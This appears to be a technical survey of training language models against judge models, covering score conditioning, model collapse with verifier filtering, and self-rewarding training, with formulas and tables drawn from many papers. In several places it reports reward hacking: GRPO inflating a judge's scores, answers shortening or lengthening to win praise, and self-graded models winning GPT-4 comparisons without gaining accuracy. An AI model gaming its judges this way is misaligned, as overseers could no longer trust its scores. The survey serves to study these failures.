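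During online training, the judge's scores for the GRPO model rose above those for the conditioned model, although the two models had similar benchmark accuracy. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that conditioning avoids reward hacking. The gap is consistent with mild score inflation under GRPO, but the comparison covers only one judge and a few dozen training steps, and GRPO's accuracy did not collapse.

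The online stage had its own instability. Average answer length shrank over the run and the training loss became erratic. The paper describes a feedback loop as the likely cause. Some of the requested praise mentioned concision, short answers earned that praise, and training strengthened the association, so the next round's answers were shorter still. The formula above would predict such a loop, since repeated requests for concision favour whatever most reliably earns that praise. When the researchers removed every request that mentioned length, answers grew steadily longer, as they usually do when reinforcement learning improves mathematical reasoning. Of the failures in this section, the shrinking answers are the clearest case that researchers have observed over repeated rounds with a language model and a judge model.

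### When a high score was luck

A model asked for a high score imitates the answers that received one, and some of those were lucky. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a small gambling game. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the recorded players chose the two equally often, a third of the episodes that paid exactly 1 came from the gamble. A learner trained on these records and asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the safe action would always have paid 1. More data does not help, because the learner is already imitating the records correctly.

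A judge whose scores vary creates the same problem. For example, one kind of answer might get a 5 half of the time and a 1 otherwise, while another kind always gets a 4. A model conditioned on a score of 5 produces only the first kind, because only that kind ever gets a 5, even though its average score is 3. A model rewarded with the scores would move towards the second kind, because the 1s lower the first kind's average reward.

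Paster and colleagues proved that conditioning on a score reliably produces the requested result only if that result does not depend on chance events outside the learner's control. To fix this, they group similar attempts and label each with its group's average return. This raised the average payoff in a gambling game from about 0 to the maximum of 1, and the score in the puzzle game 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81. The equivalent for a judge model is to grade each answer several times and use the average as the label.

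These experiments involved one round of training on recorded data. Whether more rounds help depends on what the learner is asked to achieve during them. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with two actions and two goals. Each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4, and requests for the two goals are equally common. The best policy always chooses the action that matches the requested goal, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

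A learner that starts with this policy gets worse. It takes each action in half of the attempts, and of the attempts that end at the first goal, 60% used the matching action and 40% used the other action and got there by luck. The next learner copies those proportions, so it chooses the right action only 60% of the time and succeeds in $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$ of attempts. Further rounds don't change this, because the two actions remain equally common overall. The paper's simulation, with 10,000 attempts per round, showed the same drop and no recovery.

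Mixing the requests causes the trouble, because relabelling discards what the learner was trying to do, so attempts at one goal dilute the examples for the other. If every request is for the first goal, each round instead multiplies the odds of the matching action by $0.6/0.4=1.5$. From an even start, the learner chooses it 88% of the time after five rounds and 98% after ten. Luo and colleagues request only praise, which avoids most of this dilution, but it would return if a loop reused conversations in which users asked for different kinds of answers. A loop that requests only the top score also has a drawback, since it converges on whatever earns that score most often. In the example of the two kinds of answer, it would never settle on the one that consistently scores 4.

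A judge that always gives the same answer the same mark removes luck from the scoring. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that the iterated method reaches the best policy in a deterministic environment, where each action always has the same result. If the environment is almost deterministic, performance is almost the best possible after any finite number of rounds. In the limit of endless rounds, the paper proves this for two special cases, one of them where the best policy is unique. It also holds in general if every new policy includes a small share of random actions. In some non-deterministic environments, a tiny change in the probabilities makes performance change abruptly.

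When a language model answers a single question, its own choices determine the text, and the only outside randomness is in the judge's score. A nearly deterministic environment therefore corresponds to a judge that gives the same answer nearly the same score each time. This correspondence is an inference. The proofs cover small, finite problems with unlimited data and a learner that fits the data perfectly, and both papers test their results on toy problems over many rounds, not on language models.

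### When the label loses its meaning

Even a consistent judge gives labels that become less useful as scores rise. If a fraction $z$ of outputs passes, a pass/fail label carries at most

$$H(z)=-z\log_2 z-(1-z)\log_2(1-z)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 90%, 0.19 at 97% and 0.08 at 99%. It makes no difference whether the outputs improved or the judge became lenient.

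Asking for a pass multiplies an output's probability by its chance of passing divided by the overall pass rate $z$, a factor of at most $1/z$. The request can double an output's probability when the pass rate is 50%, but can raise it by only about 3% of its original value when the pass rate is 97%, so at that rate asking for a pass has almost no effect.

The formula gives an upper limit on the information in a label, and a noisy judge's labels carry much less. In the earlier example of plain, smooth and fluent answers, the label could carry up to 0.99 bits at the start, but it carried only about 0.05 bits about the type of answer because even good answers often failed by chance.

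Rewards weaken in a similar way. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers in a group. At a pass rate of 97%, all the answers in a group of eight pass 78% of the time, leaving no differences to learn from. This loss of information follows from arithmetic, and none of the language-model studies in this section measured it from round to round.

Ranking the outputs avoids the problem. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) keeps every output so far in one pool. Each round, it re-sorts the pool by score, divides it into equal groups and labels each output with its group. It trains the model on all the groups, then conditions on the top label to generate the next batch. With five groups, the label can carry up to $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits, however high the scores climb. A KL penalty discourages every student from diverging from the original model, rather than from its predecessor.

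The researchers applied this to GPT-2 with Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, as a fixed judge. For each prompt, they recorded the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations. The average of these scores fell from 0.527 to 0.196, compared with 0.218 for PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method at the time. However, human raters who compared text from both methods on the same kind of prompt picked each as less toxic equally often.

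Lu and colleagues also compared ways of using the labels on a validation set. Training on the top group alone, instead of on all five, lowered the toxicity score from 0.194 to 0.115. But the share of distinct word pairs in the text fell from 0.79 to 0.43, and the text became much less fluent by an automatic measure. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few sequences in that group. Another variant, trained on the top group without labels, kept most of its variety, so selection alone does not explain the loss. Its toxicity score was higher, at 0.263. Requesting random labels between rounds instead of the top one gave a toxicity score of 0.286. This is consistent with the dilution that Štrupl and colleagues describe, although Lu and colleagues attribute it to less exploration of promising text.

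Because the labels are assigned by ranking, they have no fixed meaning. As training went on, the model's text became less toxic for every label, including the worst. The bottom label in a late round can therefore describe text that would have ranked higher in an early one. This does no harm if the whole pool is re-sorted each round, but a developer who reused old labels without re-sorting would train the next student on a token with two meanings.

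Pooling scores from different judges mixes answers of different quality under the same label. For example, a lenient judge might give every answer one mark more than a strict judge, up to a maximum of 5. Suppose both score the same set of answers, spread evenly over the strict judge's five marks, and the developer pools the results. A third of the examples labelled 5 are then answers that the strict judge gave a 4, and half of those labelled 4 are answers that it gave a 3. The labels don't identify the judge, so the student learns the mixture. Pooling scores from successive versions of one judge has the same effect if the scale has drifted between versions.

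Differences in strictness between tasks matter less when a model is conditioned on scores than when it is rewarded by them. Luo and colleagues note that praise is easier to earn on simple arithmetic than on hard programming, which unbalances rewards when one model trains on both. A conditioned student can see from the question which kind of task it has, and can learn what praise means for each. If two judges score the same kind of question, the student can't tell which standard applies unless the developer adds that information to the input. GRPO avoids this problem as long as a single judge scores each group, because constant leniency doesn't affect it. The harm from mixed judges is inferred from how conditioning works. Korbak, Lu, Luo and their colleagues each used one scorer per task, so their results don't test it.

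These studies also leave requests beyond the training range largely untested. If the best answer to a question earned a 4, the student has never seen an answer to that question that scored 5. It may combine lessons from other questions, as Schmidhuber hoped. Luo and colleagues compare this to an image generator drawing a banana on a surfboard after seeing bananas and surfers separately. Or it may produce something that only resembles a top answer. The main mathematics experiment by Luo and colleagues could not distinguish these outcomes, because every problem in the offline data had at least one correct answer, so requests for praise were never far outside the training range. The problem does not arise in Quark, because its top group always contains examples. In a loop that requests a fixed top mark, the judge scores each attempt, so one that falls short gets a lower label, which corrects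 the student, but one that the judge overrates enters the next training set as if it deserved a 5.

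## Does a judge's filter prevent model collapse?

Model collapse is the loss of quality and rare content that can occur when models train repeatedly on model output, with or without a judge. The reweighting formulas for repeated selection leave it out because they assume unlimited samples and perfect imitation. With finite samples, every generation makes random errors and the next one learns from them. A judge's filter can keep these errors from building up, but it also trains the student to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs it overrates.

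### How random errors build up

Suppose a student learns only how often each word occurs in a text. It then writes a text of the same length, and its successor learns from that text alone. A word that appeared once in the original has about a 63% chance of appearing in the first copy and a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds. A word that appeared ten times has an 82% chance of lasting that long. These figures follow from a formula in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), which shows that the time it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its original count. Because a lost word never comes back, only one word is left if the copying goes on long enough.

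The same thing happens to a normal distribution. Suppose each student measures the mean and variance of $n$ numbers, then draws $n$ new numbers from a normal distribution with those values for its successor to measure. The variance changes from round to round as

$$\sigma^2_{t+1}=\sigma^2_t\cdot\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

where $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is a random number with an average of $n-1$. The expected variance therefore stays the same, provided the student uses the standard correction and divides by $n-1$ when it computes the variance. If it divides by $n$, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of $(n-1)/n$ per round. For $n=100$ that is 1% per round, or 63% over a hundred rounds.

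Even with the correction, the variance goes to zero. Gains and losses multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. In a typical run with $n=100$, the variance falls by about 1% per round, and after 500 rounds less than 1% of it remains. The average over all runs holds steady only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them. Suresh and colleagues prove that the collapse takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to $n$, so with a million samples per round, sampling error alone would take a very large number of rounds to do much damage.

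Systematic errors cause collapse faster than random sampling errors do. In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated a student whose sampling favoured typical values, and the variance collapsed quickly even with 10,000 samples per round. Language models often generate text this way, because common settings favour the most probable words.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

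*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the articles, and trained its successor on the resulting dataset, which was the same size as the original. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept none of the original data, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, performance worsened only slightly.

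The experiment does not isolate random error, because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Each dataset was therefore more typical than random samples from the model would have been. The damage also had a limit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2023 version of the work, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's.

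Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers rarely discard their old data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data was therefore also model-written, but it came from outside the loop. They trained each new model either on its predecessor's stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals.

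They also analysed the two policies in linear regression, where a model predicts a number $y$ from inputs $x$. If each generation's data replaces the last, the squared error of the $n$th model is $n$ times that of the first. If the data accumulates, the error is

$$E_n=E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1\approx1.64\,E_1$$

When batch $i$ arrives, it makes up $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. These terms sum to less than 1.65, however many rounds follow.

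The table compares the theory with one of the experiments, which used a 9-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model's loss on real stories started at 1.82 (lower is better).

| Training data for each new model | Theory: error of the tenth model, relative to the first | GPT-2: loss of the fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 10 | 2.39 |
| Latest model's output only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 2.18 |
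| All batches so far, including the original | 1.55 | 1.74 |
| The same total amount of real data | about 0.1 | not tested |

Accumulation also worked when the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which favours probable words. At that temperature, the fourth model's loss was 1.75 with accumulation and 5.82 with replacement. Accumulation worked less well for a face-image generator, whose error kept rising slowly. Its faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

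Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the dispute continued because ten batches of real data would have cut the error to about a tenth (last row of the table). In the theory, adding nine batches of synthetic data to the first real batch leaves the model slightly worse than training on that real batch alone. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had already described collapse as a change in scaling laws, the rules that predict how much a model improves with more data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) then showed for regression that a model can stop improving as its training set grows, even when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. It also found that larger models can make this worse. These results are compatible with a bounded error, which need not keep falling as data is added.

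Much of the disagreement about model collapse was over definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two research groups looked at the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. One group called it collapse, and the other called it evidence that collapse had been avoided.

Work from 2026 has largely settled the extreme cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and reports that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), careful accumulation avoids catastrophe, but synthetic data still limits the benefits of scale. How much it limits them remains open, and the standard for avoiding collapse has become stricter. *When Does Model Collapse Occur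 in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, which is the comparison in the table's last row. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites a proof that accumulation can still lead to the true distribution under conditions that include a growing initial sample of real data.

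Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) object in *SynthSentry* that accumulation assumes developers can tell real text from synthetic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not have to do this in their experiments because they kept all the data, but a developer who wants to hold the share of real data at a chosen level does. In their own small fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text.

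A model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the samples grow fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated training as a random walk, in which each round moves the model's parameters by a random step and larger samples make the steps smaller. The total distance stays bounded only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds, which soon takes a lot of compute. A filter can instead pull the model back after each step.

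### How accurate must the judge be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good such a filter has to be, though only for a single round. A model labels examples as belonging to one of two classes and gets a fraction $p$ of them wrong. A judge, which the paper calls a verifier, keeps a correct label with probability $\phi$ and an incorrect one with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the labels that remain is perfectly accurate if

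$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

which is the same as requiring that correct labels outnumber incorrect ones after filtering. Otherwise, the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. For example, suppose 60% of the labels are wrong and the judge keeps 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones. Of every 100 labels, 36 correct and 30 incorrect ones remain, so the training succeeds. Without a filter it would have failed.

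A slim majority is enough in this theory because the remaining errors largely cancel out. Real errors may not, since a model tends to repeat the same kind of mistake. The all-or-nothing result also depends on unlimited data. In simulations with limited data, a weak judge worked best with around 10,000 examples, and adding more made the new model worse.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a task with exact answers, predicting the eigenvalues of small matrices. (Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space.) Their model's first choice was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time, but the model could not pick out the good candidates. The one it rated most probable was within 1% only 19.2% of the time.

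A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original amount of data, did worse than the original model. Filtering the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. The researchers then made the checker let through some wrong answers, and the new model still beat the original when about half of them got through. The formula was stricter than necessary in this test. Because 80% of the original model's answers were wrong, it would have allowed only a quarter of the wrong answers through.

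A second test, on news summaries, showed that a more capable model is not always a better judge. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a news dataset and had it summarise all the articles. They kept the summaries to which either this Llama-2 or a fine-tuned Llama-3 assigned the highest probability. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but training on the ones it selected worked about as well as training on a random selection. Training on the ones Llama-2 selected produced a better model than the original. Part of that gain may have come from the additional articles, since the original model had trained on only an eighth of them.

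### Many rounds with a biased judge

What happens over many rounds is the subject of *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses linear regression, where the true relationship is $y=x^\top\theta^\star+\text{noise}$ and the student tries to estimate $\theta^\star$. The judge has a belief of its own, $\theta_c$, and accepts an example if $y$ is close enough to what that belief predicts:

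$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\|x\|+\sigma_c$$

Here $r$ sets how strict the judge is, $\sigma_c$ is the judge's allowance for noise, and the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the judge's bias. The student makes its first estimate from real data. Then, in each round, it generates examples, the judge accepts or rejects them, and the student makes a new estimate using only the accepted ones.

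The analysis breaks the problem down into estimates of single numbers. Suppose the student first averages $n_0$ real measurements with noise of standard deviation 1, so that its expected squared error is $1/n_0$. After one round with $n_1$ accepted synthetic measurements, the error is approximately

$$\frac{m_2}{n_1}+\frac{m_2^2+m_1m_3}{n_0}+m_1^2$$

where $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the mean, the variance and a measure of the asymmetry of the noise that passes a filter centred on the judge's belief. The first term is new sampling error, which more synthetic data can remove. The second is what remains of the student's original error, and it shrinks because $m_2$ is less than 1. The third comes from the judge's bias, and no amount of synthetic data reduces it. Filtering helps when it removes more variance than it adds bias.

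In an invented example, the true value is 0 and the student starts with 100 real measurements, so its typical error is 0.1. The judge accepts any measurement within 1 of its belief, and synthetic data is unlimited. Each round closes about 71% of the gap between the student's estimate and the judge's belief. The table gives the expected squared error relative to its starting value.

| Judge's belief | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | In the long run |
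|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| 0.20 | 2.10 | 3.36 | 4.00 |

When the judge's error is 0.12, the first round improves the student, but the second leaves it worse than it was at the start. A developer who tested only one round would have approved the loop. The first round helps if the judge's error is below about 0.135, but a lasting gain requires an error below 0.1, the student's typical error at the start. A student that starts with more real data needs a more accurate judge.

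Yi and colleagues prove the general result for $p$ dimensions, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $n_j$ accepted examples per dimension in round $j$. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the student's estimate and the judge's belief after $k$ rounds. For some $\rho$ below 1,

$$D_k\le\rho^{2k}D_0+p\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_k}+\frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-1}}+\dots+\frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_1}\right)$$

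The first term is the influence of the student's starting point, which fades over time. The second is the accumulated sampling error, in which older errors count for less and less. With a constant sample size, the student keeps fluctuating within a limited distance of the judge's belief. If the sample size grows without limit, at any speed, the student converges to that belief. Without a judge, nothing pulls the student back, and the sampling errors add up. A stricter judge makes the student converge faster but does not change where it ends up.

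Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a neural network to provide this pull. The network learns from examples that people or a machine have labelled as good, so those labels determine what the training converges to. The paper claims convergence with a constant sample size, but its proof assumes that the noise shrinks to zero, which again requires growing samples. Its experiments use simulated data from a normal distribution.

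### Tests on images and summaries

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round it kept the most realistic 10% of the generator's images of each digit, so that easy digits would not make up most of the selection. After 40 rounds, the generator had an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. (FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.) Without the filter, image quality deteriorated severely.

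The generator was initially trained on 500 real images and the strongest judge on all 60,000, so the loop passed on information from real images outside the generator's training data. Judges trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and the weakest made the generator level off early or get worse. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, the filter no longer improved it but still prevented the collapse that occurred without filtering. This fits the theory, in which a judge can improve the student only if it has more information than the student, but can limit random drift even without that advantage.

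The language experiment provides less evidence about collapse. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, to write one-sentence news summaries. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with summaries written by people. Scores on test articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off. The filter relied on human summaries, so the experiment did not test a model acting as a biased judge. Without the filter, the model stayed close to its starting score throughout, so there was no collapse for the filter to prevent.

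### What a filter leaves unsolved

The convergence proof doesn't cover variety, because it assumes that the student always adds the right amount of noise and has to learn only the centre of the distribution. A generative model also learns how widely its outputs should vary, and a filter that rejects unusual examples narrows that range. In the invented example, the accepted measurements have about 29% of the original variance after one round. With 100 unfiltered samples per round, a typical run would take more than a hundred rounds to lose that much variance. A filter can therefore stop the average from drifting while speeding up the loss of rare content.

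Shabgahi and colleagues filter in the opposite direction. Their method ignores words that the model already predicts with high confidence, which are more common in its own output. This gives unusual words more weight. They tested it on Llama and Gemma models while the share of real data fell from 100% to 15% over six stages. The models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The method uses no judge of quality, so it preserves variety but does not help the student tell good answers from bad ones. In a simulation with a normal distribution, setting the confidence threshold too low could make the variance grow without limit.

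A judge also needs to reject errors in both directions. Yi and colleagues prove that if it rejects only values that are too high, the student's estimate never settles and reaches lower and lower values. Similarly, a judge that penalised answers for too little detail but never for too much might make them longer every round, although the proof covers only the estimation of a single number.

Even a two-sided judge limits how much the model can improve, and more synthetic data doesn't raise that limit. In the digit experiment, Yi and colleagues also tracked the negative ELBO, which is lower when a model accounts better for real test images. It fell for 10 to 15 rounds and then rose, ending near 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92 for the model trained on all the real images. Adding 50,000 synthetic images per round instead of 5,000 sped up the early improvement but led to almost the same final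 value. The digits kept getting sharper throughout, which was what the judge selected for. Once the filter has controlled the random errors, further rounds mainly move the student toward what the judge favors, and only a better judge or new data from outside the loop can improve it further.

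## Do models that grade themselves keep improving?

A student model trained by a fixed judge stops improving at the limits of what that judge knows. Self-rewarding training tries to raise those limits by making the student its own judge, so that each round can improve both its judging and its answers. Models trained this way usually improve for a few rounds, as measured by other judge models that compare their answers. On tests with known answers, most gains are small, and some models get worse.

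### The original procedure

Yuan and colleagues introduced the method with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first created Model 1 by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 top-ranked human answers from the Open Assistant dataset and on the 1,630 grading examples they had checked against human rankings.

A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones. Model 1 wrote four answers to each prompt and graded them on the cumulative five-point rubric described earlier, writing a short justification before giving each total. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed 3,964 preference pairs, and DPO on these pairs produced Model 2. Model 2 then answered and graded prompts in the same way, producing 6,942 pairs to train Model 3.

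The paper counts three iterations, but the first used only the seed data, so the model trained on its own grades just twice. The training also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare saved versions and decide when to stop each round of DPO.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Answer length, relative to Model 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
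| Answer pairs ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

The win rate doubled, but GPT-4 was the judge, and answers more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get better ratings. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and the later models beat the baseline by wider margins. These results support GPT-4's ratings, though the sample was small.

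Two rounds of self-rewarding also improved the model's judging, raising its agreement with human rankings by 3 percentage points without any new grading examples. The original grading examples had raised agreement far more, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The wording of the rubric mattered even more. Before the model had seen any grading examples, it agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs when the prompt used cumulative points, but on only 26.6% when the prompt offered five levels of quality to choose from.

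On three of the four tests with known answers, each round made the model slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts had little to do with the skills these tests measure. That may be right, but the model still learned to write answers that people and GPT-4 preferred without becoming more accurate.

### Smaller models, longer answers

Later studies repeated the procedure with smaller models and more rounds. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They also reported a length-controlled win rate, which reduces the effect of the judge's preference for long answers.

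| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Answer length, relative to start | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K | 49.4% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 49.8% |

The ordinary win rate rose in every round. The length-controlled win rate peaked after the first round and then fell almost to its starting level, and math scores barely changed. Most of the apparent progress after the first round therefore came from longer responses.

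One reason is that small models grade badly. Zhou and colleagues tested the graders on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. In their written grades, the instruction-tuned model picked the right answer about 60% of the time and a weaker version of Mistral-7B about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

### When winner and loser look alike

Better graders face a different problem, according to *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). As a student improves, its worst answers improve too. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for winning and losing answers shrank ninefold. Llama's internal representations of the two kinds of answer also became more similar.

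DPO learns from the difference between them. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the gradient of its loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

where $\hat r$ measures how much more strongly the student prefers the winner than the reference model does. The first term in the bracket makes the winner more probable and the second makes the loser less so. If the two answers are nearly identical, the terms almost cancel. The paper proves that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the internal representations, and concludes that training collapses. That is stronger than its own results support, since ordinary self-rewarding was still making some progress in the fourth round.

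A smaller gap also makes the labels less reliable. Suppose a judge's errors are normally distributed and it initially ranks 93% of typical pairs correctly. If the gap shrinks to a ninth and the errors stay the same size, it ranks only 57% correctly.

The proposed remedy takes losers from an earlier model and winners from a later one. In each round, the current model and the starting model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all of them. The current model's highest-graded answer becomes the winner, and the lowest-graded answer from either model becomes the loser. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model grades the best of these above the existing winner, that answer replaces the winner. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

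Each round of this method trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. GPT-4o judged the first two measures in the table. The last two use known answers or executable tests.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.7% | 6.3 | 53.0% | 22.0% |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 13.3% | 6.7 | 53.2% | 23.2% |
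| Round 2 | 17.0% | 7.7 | 54.6% | 23.8% |
| Round 3 | 17.5% | 9.4 | 54.9% | 23.8% |
| Round 4 | 19.9% | 8.8 | 55.0% | 23.8% |
| Temporal method, round 1 | 20.5% | 11.3 | 55.9% | 24.4% |
| Round 2 | 27.9% | 14.6 | 56.3% | 26.2% |

(The paper elsewhere gives 24.1% instead of 20.5% for the temporal method's first round.)

The temporal method beat ordinary self-rewarding by 8 points on the length-controlled win rate but by only 1.3 points on GSM8K. On HumanEval, it solved about four more of the 164 problems. Most of the improvement came from using losers from the starting model, which gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.7% after four rounds without the future model. However, these losers differ from the winners in every way the student has changed since the start, so the pairs may also reinforce changes unrelated to quality.

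The student's own grading remained a weakness. When the researchers replaced it with Auto-J-13B, a separate judge model, both methods improved.

### Agreement as a substitute for truth

If a model cannot check its grades against the truth, it can at least check them against each other. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the rankings of successive models. Each prompt gets five answers, which the current model and its predecessor both rank. The share of pairs that they put in the same order, averaged over all prompts, is the consistency rate $C$. The next model then trains on

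$$C\cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

so the reversed pair also gets some weight. For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the student's implied preference for the winner equals $C$. If the rankings agree on 73% of pairs, training aims for a 73% preference instead of pushing it towards 100%. Because $C$ is an average over the whole round, the method makes all of the training more cautious and does not single out doubtful pairs.

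The researchers measured progress on five tests of science, everyday reasoning and mathematics, all with exact answers. The training prompts came from the same sources as the tests. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Llama-3: start, round 1, round 2 | Llama-2: start, round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.2, 81.0, 80.7 | 49.4, 48.0, 40.1 |
| CREAM | 80.2, 81.7, 83.4 | 49.4, 48.8, 50.5 |
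| Outside judge with access to the answers | 80.2, 83.1, 82.1 | 49.4, 58.9, 59.4 |

Here the self-reward was the implicit DPO reward, which measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the original model. The researchers chose it because these small models graded poorly when asked for written scores. With written grades, performance fell from the first round.

CREAM kept the weaker model from collapsing and improved the stronger one. The weaker model scored about 9 points higher when trained with an outside judge that had the right answers than with CREAM, and this gap is roughly how much it lost by not having an outside check. The consistency rate cannot detect when two successive models agree because they share a mistake.

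Zhou and colleagues compare two graders inside the same model, the written judge and the implicit DPO reward. During ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 50 to 52% of new pairs of answers, about the rate expected if the written judge were choosing at random.

SCIR adds a training penalty for disagreement between two graders and applies DPO only to pairs on which they agree. Such a filter can work well when the graders make independent mistakes. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, they agree on 54% of pairs and are right about 78% of those. But training the graders to agree may also teach them each other's mistakes, so their agreement could become weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. This did not seem to happen with the instruction-tuned model, where the agreed verdicts on RewardBench became more accurate from round to round.

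After three rounds of SCIR, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% on Mistral-7B and from 22.1% to 35.0% on the instruction-tuned version. GSM8K scores fell slightly on both, from 36.6% to 36.5% and from 49.2% to 48.9%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the flat scores to low learning rates and unrelated training data. SCIR therefore made the models better at judging and at writing answers that GPT-4 prefers. Another approach, Meta-Rewarding, has the model grade its own gradings.

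### What the theory guarantees

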